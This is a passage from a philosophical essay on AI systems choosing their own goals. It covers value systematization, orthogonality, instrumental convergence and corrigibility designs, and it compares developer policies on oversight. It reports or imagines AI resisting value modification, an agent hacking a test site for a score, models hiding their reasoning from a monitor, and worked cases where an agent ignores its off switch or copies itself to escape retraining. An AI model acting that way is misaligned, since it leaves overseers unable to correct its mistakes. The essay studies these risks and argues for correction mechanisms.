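The fine-tuning bypassed whatever ability the model had to assess its new values, so none of this shows a model choosing them. A broad change in a model's answers also doesn't prove that it has a new terminal goal. It may have learned to write like a careless or malicious adviser without pursuing a goal.

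An agent with a goal it wanted to keep might resist such training. Arike and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model sometimes acted to stop its values from being modified, without being prompted to. Their only example is Claude 3 Opus, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is among other models.

### Recasting many values as one

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent's values might change as it tries to make sense of them, by learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. In ethics, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about welfare, a value that covers many of those intuitions.

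An agent that does this has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of the values and goals it already has. Suppose the plant-database agent values correct Latin names, a full record of the language, and prompt replies to the speakers' families. It could recast all three as ways of preserving knowledge, then resolve conflicts between them by choosing the option that preserves more. But it would then value replying to the families only because replies make them more willing to arrange recordings. Nobody at the institute would notice a difference until the last recording was finished, when the agent might stop writing to the families.

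Ngo worries about this kind of change because good behaviour can turn from a terminal goal into an instrumental one while looking the same from outside. In one of his examples, a system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources comes to value power over the world. The change can also be benign, since a system that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards other agents.

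The finality argument seems to imply that an agent would avoid such changes, since they put its present values at risk. But those values may be too vague to settle what it should do, as they were when the agent discovered two languages where it had expected one. If the agent already cares about having simple, consistent values, it can also approve of the change by its present standards.

There are good reasons to doubt that every agent will systematize its values. An agent can deal with conflicts without a theory by going with whichever value seems stronger at the time, as people often do. It can also use a broad value as a convenient summary without caring about it. A man who wants his two nieces to have good teachers may campaign for better schools everywhere and still care only about the nieces. Ngo's argument doesn't require every agent to systematize its values, and he suggests that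 AI systems may do it much less than people do. He also describes an opposite process, *value concretization*. For example, a system that values acquiring resources might end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its later training.

Much of what Ngo describes would happen without the model reflecting on its values. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might merge several values. He separately imagines a model that reasons about which new values would best fit its old ones and intends later training to build its conclusions into its weights. That would be much closer to choosing its own values.

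Ngo's argument is theoretical. The closest he comes to an example from AI is "grokking", in which a neural network that appears to have stopped learning becomes much better at new cases after further training. But grokking is a change in a network's ability to solve problems rather than in its values.

Asking a model for its principles, pointing out a conflict and recording its revised version would not be enough to show a lasting change. As Natangelo points out, users can't change a model's weights in conversation, so the revision lasts only as long as it stays in the context or the notes. He proposes that a system with persistent goals should openly acknowledge revising an objective and record the new version as a commitment. A researcher could then start a new session with that record and see whether the model acts on the revised principle in cases the earlier conversation didn't cover.

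The researcher would also need to know whether the model would have accepted any suggested revision. One test is to give some models a good argument for a change and others a bad one. If both groups revise their principles equally often, the models are probably responding to the suggestion rather than the quality of the argument, however well they explain the change afterwards.

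## Would self-chosen goals be safe?

Stability and safety are separate properties. The plant-database agent could keep one goal for decades and do harm the whole time, or it could change its goals every week and never hurt anyone.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | It records the language for years and stops whenever a family asks it to | It records the language for years and secretly goes on recording families who have refused |
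| Unstable | It takes up sundials, knots and seed catalogues in turn and finishes none of them | It spends a week trying to get a rival department closed, then loses interest |

Stability makes a good goal more useful and a bad one more dangerous. If developers aren't sure which kind of goal an agent has, they will want to be able to change it. An agent that lets them do so is corrigible, and its goal can still remain completely stable when they don't intervene.

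Goals an agent chooses for itself are also harder to foresee. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a very intelligent agent will do: from its designers' skill in giving it a goal, from the human mind it copies (if it copies one), and from the instrumental reasons that nearly any goal provides. If the agent picks its own goal, the designers' skill helps only if they can also predict how it will pick. Some people have hoped that designers wouldn't need to predict this, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would choose well.

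### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky was once among them. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors". He expected minds smarter than ours to build still smarter ones, and thought people then alive might see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever they were. He also thought an AI that began with no goals could reason its way to one. In a message to Bostrom that February, Yudkowsky (1999) went further, claiming that posthumans would find their own goals by logic, "totally independent of what goals they start with".

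His argument went roughly like this:

1. Start with an AI that has no goals.
2. Either at least one goal has value, or none does.
3. If none does, it makes no difference what the AI does, so it can ignore that possibility when it decides how to act.
4. So it should act as if some goal has value.
5. It doesn't know which one, but a superintelligence could find out, so it should help to bring a superintelligence about.

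Steps 3 and 4 work like an expected utility calculation. If *p* is the probability that some goal has value, and *V* is what an option is worth in that case, the option's expected value is (*p* × *V*) + ((1 − *p*) × 0). The second term is zero for every option, so it can't affect the choice, however small *p* is.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is that it assigns zero value to every outcome if objective value doesn't exist. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that a goal may have value to the agent and to nobody else. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that objective value exists. Building a superintelligence is worth 10 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Looking after the people nearby is worth 2 if objective value exists, and 5 to those people if it doesn't. Yudkowsky's calculation favours the superintelligence, by 1 to 0.2. If what matters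 to people also counts, looking after them wins by 4.7 to 1. This comparison assumes that the two kinds of value fit on one scale, which a realist might dispute. Yudkowsky's argument also needs an AI that is already disposed to do what has value, because an AI with no motives could accept every step and do nothing.

Yudkowsky's confidence rested on a strong form of realism. In another message, he explained his view at the time that some goals are objective facts about the universe, which any rational system will discover just as it will discover the speed of light. In January 1999, he even suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence). That would make the machine right by definition, so it could hardly reassure anyone worried about what the machine might do.

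Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, pointed out that the plan gives a superintelligence a goal it can never achieve if there is no objective morality, which is very dangerous. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that it would be dumb to persist blindly with an obviously unachievable goal, and that a smart enough AI wouldn't. Yudkowsky (1998) had already predicted that the AI would most likely shut down if its reasoning failed, calling this a "fail-safe" design. But the AI would shut down only if it noticed the failure and wanted nothing else by then. An AI that had spent years gathering computers to look for the meaning of life might conclude that it needed more computers, rather than that the search was hopeless.

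He gave up this plan over the next few years. A later post on the SL4 mailing list describes "volition-based Friendliness" as the best model of morality he could come up with in 2001. According to the post, the approach's core instruction was to be the AI "that the best possible programmer would have built", so that the AI would not be stuck with its actual programmers' mistakes.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, where their wishes would then agree. Suppose a woman asks for the blue bottle because she thinks it contains cough medicine, but it contains bleach. A helper who extrapolates her wish brings her the medicine.

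In both plans, the machine works out something that its makers can't. In the 1999 plan, it was supposed to discover what was valuable in the universe, regardless of what people thought. In the 2004 plan, it was supposed to work out what people would want, and its designers had to make sure it kept that aim as it rewrote itself. The later plan is safer in one respect, because an AI that followed it correctly could not end up with an aim unrelated to human wishes. But someone still has to decide whose wishes count and what to do when they disagree.

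Bostrom quotes an example from Yudkowsky's later work that also fits Yudkowsky's own earlier mistake. The covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably thought of the woman as attractive in herself and forgot to ask whether a giant insect would find her so. Someone who expects every intelligent machine to be drawn to what is good may likewise have forgotten to ask whether a machine would find it attractive.

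### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom turned this point into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on what its terminal goal could be. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent agent could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

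Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If Hume is right, an agent can know everything and still lack the desire to be good. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs alone can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming them. Engineers might also build a system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires but still steers very effectively towards a result.

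In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, with some exceptions. He thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would take twenty years to check what they were.

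Armstrong's best argument is that denying this has implausible consequences. If no efficient agent could have the goal of covering Wales with garden gnomes, then a human society with huge resources and a million years could not build one that did. It would fail even if a powerful being promised never to switch the agent on and threatened to destroy everyone unless the society built it. The society also could not efficiently pursue the goal itself, though people have organised themselves around stranger projects. Armstrong adds that human goals already vary enormously, and that anyone who could program a human-level AI could probably give it any goal that some human has had.

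These arguments make it hard to believe that intelligence *rules out* bad goals, but they show much less about which goals intelligent agents will probably have. Armstrong says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. He also says the thesis concerns which agents can exist, and he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent changes. A gnome-loving agent may be possible but unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. If the agent can revise its goals, it might not keep that one for long, and Armstrong's argument doesn't show which goal it would adopt next.

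### Would reflection lead to good aims?

The philosopher Steve Petersen is optimistic about the goals a superintelligence would choose. He accepts that people can't simply write a complicated final goal into one, and infers that it would have to learn its goal. He argues that this would in effect require it to reason about its goals and check how well they fit together, much as Richardson thinks people do with their vague ends. Petersen also thinks a superintelligence would see especially clearly that there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's. In making its goals fit together, it would therefore tend to take other people's goals into account, which is a large part of being ethical.

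The first half of this is plausible. An agent whose goal is too vague to act on has to interpret it somehow, as the plant-database agent did when it found two languages where it had expected one. The second half is more doubtful. If the agent may change a great deal by next year, its future self is in some ways like another person. The agent might conclude that it should care about other people as it cares about its future self, but it could just as coherently conclude that it needn't care much about its future self. Street's example of a coherent Caligula illustrates how an agent's values can all fit together and still be terrible.

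Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection to the argument for AI risk, which they say relies on two notions of intelligence. Its defenders assume general intelligence of the kind people have when they argue that a superintelligence would escape human control, but only skill in choosing means when they argue that it could have any goal. People can reflect on their goals and give them up, so it isn't obvious that a generally intelligent machine would keep the goal of making paper clips. If the two premises use different notions of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

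Defenders can reply by using the same notion of intelligence throughout. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that outdoes the best human in all or almost all tasks. Those tasks would include writing about ethics, so such a machine could think about whether paper clips matter. But it need not act on its conclusions, just as an anthropologist can explain a religion's food laws without following them. Defenders can therefore keep both premises if they accept that the machine can reflect on its goals and they explain why this reflection might not improve them.

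Müller and Cannon still have a reasonable objection to the idea of a machine that can outwit every human but has never noticed that it has a goal, and Totschnig makes a similar one. But if the machine does notice its goal and reconsider it, what it does next depends on the standards it judges by, and general intelligence doesn't guarantee that those standards will be good.

Moral realism doesn't fill this gap by itself. For objective moral truths to keep people safe from a machine that chose its own goals, all of the following would have to be true:

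- There are such truths.
- The machine discovers them.
- They move it to act.
- It discovers them before it does serious harm.
- They require it to treat human beings well.

Parfit could be right about the first without any of the others following. Even if each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 59% (0.9⁵). Realists tend to neglect the last condition. If the objective truth is that the interests of all sentient beings count equally, a machine that acted on it might change farms and cities in ways most people would consider catastrophic. A realist could reply that people ought to accept this, but the machine would still be dangerous even if the realist were right.

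Safety doesn't require realism either. If engineers reliably gave a machine a lasting concern for people, that concern would protect them whether or not it matched any objective value.

### What nearly any goal gives an agent reason to do

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a reason to doubt that a self-chosen goal would be safe just because it is modest, like counting sand. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wanted nothing but more decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that was the best way to get them, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came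 to expect more decimals from destroying the human species.

Giving an agent a small goal doesn't necessarily make it safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to count them repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. The plant-database agent could likewise check its dictionary forever, though it would be less likely to if it had other uses for its time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently only trying to get a good test score.

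Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the thesis on an agent called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. More resources might be useful to Sia, he argues, but that doesn't mean it is rational for her to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his own aims, but he isn't trying to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failing. Likewise, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her own mind would delay the delivery.

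Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases Sia towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the idea that a superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

An invented example shows how a bias towards options that leave more choices later can arise. One door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a choice between B and C. If nothing favours any outcome in advance, each has a one in three chance of being the one Sia likes best, so she will take the second door two times out of three. If the second door led to nine outcomes, she would take it nine times out of ten. But she might take it to get something quite harmless, and having more options isn't the same as having power over other people.

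Sharadin takes up the view that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, and favours judging this by comparing one action with another. Buying a warehouse of computers *rather than sitting idle* might promote the plant-database agent's goal of finishing its dictionary, but buying them *rather than telephoning the oldest speaker this week* probably wouldn't. Sharadin favours this approach because doing nothing can't always be the baseline. If a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

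On this view, the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes nearly any goal is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative to acquiring them. Sharadin argues that this undermines Bostrom's conclusion, and that the main rival account of promotion doesn't support it either. He is right that we can predict little about what an agent will do from its having a reason to prefer computers to idleness, because agents usually have better options than idleness. But a defender of Bostrom needn't claim that grabbing resources is always the best option, because it would be bad enough if it were the best option for a powerful agent in a few situations that agents were likely to reach.

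Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closest to settling when that might happen. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and ignorance of its goals as a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. Within this framework, he finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that we can't rank all of an agent's options by how much power they give it. For example, whether control of a river or control of a railway gives an agent more power may depend on what it wants to do. In that case, nobody can predict which it will choose without knowing its goals.

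The exception is an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Control over everything includes both the river and the railway, so an agent with nearly any goal would favour it. Tarsney's result therefore has little relevance to the plant-database agent, which could at most take over a botanical institute, and more to a system that could realistically take over a country. He doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, because he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of an agent.

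All this also applies to goals that people assign. An agent told to cure malaria could have the same reason to acquire laboratories as one that took up the cause by itself. Self-chosen goals aren't random either, because an agent picks them with motives that training has already shaped. Gallow concedes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task. The particular danger of a self-chosen goal is that the agent may start to pursue it before anyone has examined it or thought about what the agent would have reason to do to achieve it.

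Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, concludes that people should manage tendencies such as self-preservation and not expect to eliminate them. Following Aristotle, he treats an AI system as an artefact whose ends come from outside it, through design, training and use. Reaching a long-term end requires certain conditions, just as a saw must be hard if it is to cut. Some tendencies towards self-preservation would then be part of pursuing any long-term end. Others might arise by accident from interactions between training, users and equipment. Fourie's conclusion would still apply if the system had chosen its own end, although his description of its ends as external would not.

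### Goals that leave room for correction

If people can't be sure that an agent's goal is good, they can try to build an agent that doesn't resist when they change its goal. This is difficult. As Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off.

Russell's machines would try to work out what people want, stay uncertain about it, and treat an attempt to switch them off as information about what they want. Suppose the plant-database agent is considering a large merger of old records. It assigns a 70% chance that the institute would want the merger, making it worth 10, and a 30% chance that the merger would be a disaster, worth −20.

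- If the agent goes ahead, the expected value is (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the merger and lets the institute stop it, the value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the institute stops only the bad merger.

So the agent has good reason to let the institute keep the off switch, but that reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99% sure that the merger is good, and that the institute stops every bad merger but also wrongly stops 5% of good ones. Going ahead is now worth (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 20) = 9.7, while letting the institute decide is worth 0.99 × 10 × 0.95, or about 9.4, so the agent would do better to ignore the switch.

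In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) notes the more basic limit that the result holds only for an agent already trying to satisfy human wishes. If the agent has chosen the dictionary for its own sake, it may learn nothing about the dictionary's value from the institute's wish to switch it off. In that case, it does not have Russell's reason to comply.

Hudson proposes a method for nearly any goal. In his example, a robot must cross a grid to reach a target. One tile on the direct route may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers forbid the robot to refuse a request, it has an incentive to press the button first. If they reward it for accepting, it may go back over the tile to trigger more requests.

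Hudson instead lets the robot refuse requests at no cost, so it has no need to press the button. He then scores each action by how well it would do under the original goal *if the robot refused*, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The scores apply to one step at a time, so the robot gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. Here are some invented figures, with a target worth 10, a detour that costs 2, a 50% chance of a request and a bonus of 1:

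| Action | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by refusing. Under the new one, it goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks. Hudson proves that, given certain assumptions, this works without reducing performance, and reports that it worked in simple grid worlds. He also found that when a version of the idea was written into language models' prompts, they were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. That is encouraging, but a prompt is a much weaker guarantee than a goal with the right structure.

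Hudson's proof covers only goals that place no value on the agent's having them, such as a robot's goal of reaching a tile. But on Frankfurt's account, an agent that cares about something also wants to go on caring about it. The more fully the plant-database agent made the dictionary its own in Frankfurt's sense, the less the proof would apply to it. A self-chosen goal could be corrigible, but probably only if the agent also cared about something else, such as the institute's right to correct it.

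### What developers permit

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave, and they approach this problem differently. In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec itself. It forbids the model to adopt other goals as ends in themselves, including self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and gathering computing power. Under this rule, the plant-database agent could presumably record the language in its spare hours, since the institute had told it to use them as it liked. It could not make the dictionary a terminal goal that it would keep pursuing after the institute withdrew permission.

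In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic hopes that a model will come to hold values such as honesty and care for others as its own, and endorse them on reflection. For now, though, it asks the model to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it. The model may object and may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to prevent people from correcting it. Anthropic also recognises that a model's agreement with the document is weak evidence that the document is right, because training on the document helps produce that agreement.

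OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in practice than they appear to, since neither lets a model adopt a terminal goal and defend it against the company. They differ more over what should keep the model in line. OpenAI limits which goals a model may have, while Anthropic allows it values of its own and limits what it may do to act on them. Anthropic's approach is harder to achieve because the model has to care about something and still accept that other people may change it. People sometimes manage this, as when a surgeon who is sure of her own judgement still lets a nurse halt the operation to recount the swabs.

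### For and against values of one's own

The best argument for giving a system values of its own is that an obedient system behaves only as well as whoever controls it. Suppose a new director orders the plant-database agent to sell the speakers' recordings without their families' consent. An agent that cares only about following instructions will do it, whereas one that cares about the families may refuse. Its values would also guide it in unfamiliar situations, which its instructions often don't cover.

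But the same independence would let it refuse when the director was right. People have this problem with one another too, and deal with it partly by getting to know each other over years. They have less experience with machines, and a system's account of its own values may be something it learned to write. A mistake could also be much larger, because a stubborn archivist affects only one archive, while ten thousand copies of an agent might all make the same mistake at once.

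These arguments are less opposed than they seem, because refusing to do something is different from resisting correction. If the agent refuses to sell the recordings, the director can retrain it or sell them himself. But if the agent copies itself to another computer so that nobody can retrain it, people lose the means to find and correct its mistakes.

Suppose the agent disagrees with the institute about whether to change one of its goals. If the agent is right and gives way, the result is 1 unit of harm. If it is wrong and successfully resists, the result is 20 units. It should resist only if its chance of being right is above 20 in 21, or about 95%. These invented figures show why even an agent with good values could have reason to accept correction if irreversible mistakes are much worse than reversible ones.

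An agent might well be more than 95% confident that it is right, and it might still be wrong. This is the best reason for a rule against resisting retraining, however confident the agent is. Under this rule, the institute will sometimes retrain an agent that is right, which will become harder to justify as people get better at checking what a system values.

Van Lier and colleagues offer a way to decide how much freedom to give a system in the meantime. They think perfect alignment is impossible because nobody has clear authority to choose the values, the values may conflict or change, and engineers may fail to convey them fully. Building a machine that is a moral agent wouldn't solve the problem, because its values might not be ours. They therefore ask when the remaining risk of misalignment is acceptable, and compare it to the risk of children falling in a playground. A designer can't prevent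 every fall but can make sure nobody falls far or lands on concrete.

On their account, three conditions have to hold. The possible harm must be limited, taking into account how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone could undo it. The risk must be justifiable to the people who bear it, and their tolerating it isn't enough, since they may lack information or alternatives. And people must be able to revise the assessment later, because something that was safe when it was built can become dangerous, as some playground equipment did when hotter summers made it burn children.

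Van Lier and colleagues also want developers to introduce robots in stages. Developers would first make clear what the robot can and can't do, then match it to a suitable setting, and then see how it behaves in public places before allowing it into private homes. They compare this to living with animals. People can't predict exactly what a dog will do, but they know roughly what it can do and plan around that.

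These conditions were developed for robots that don't choose their own final goals, but they transfer fairly well to the plant-database agent. The one difficulty is that a dog's body limits what it can do, no matter what it wants, whereas a software agent is limited mostly by the permissions people give it. The institute could let the agent choose projects that need only a telephone line and a small budget, ask the families before it records anyone, and review the arrangement every few months. If the agent then asked for its own bank account and the power to hire people, the institute would have to assess the risk again, even if the dictionary was going well.
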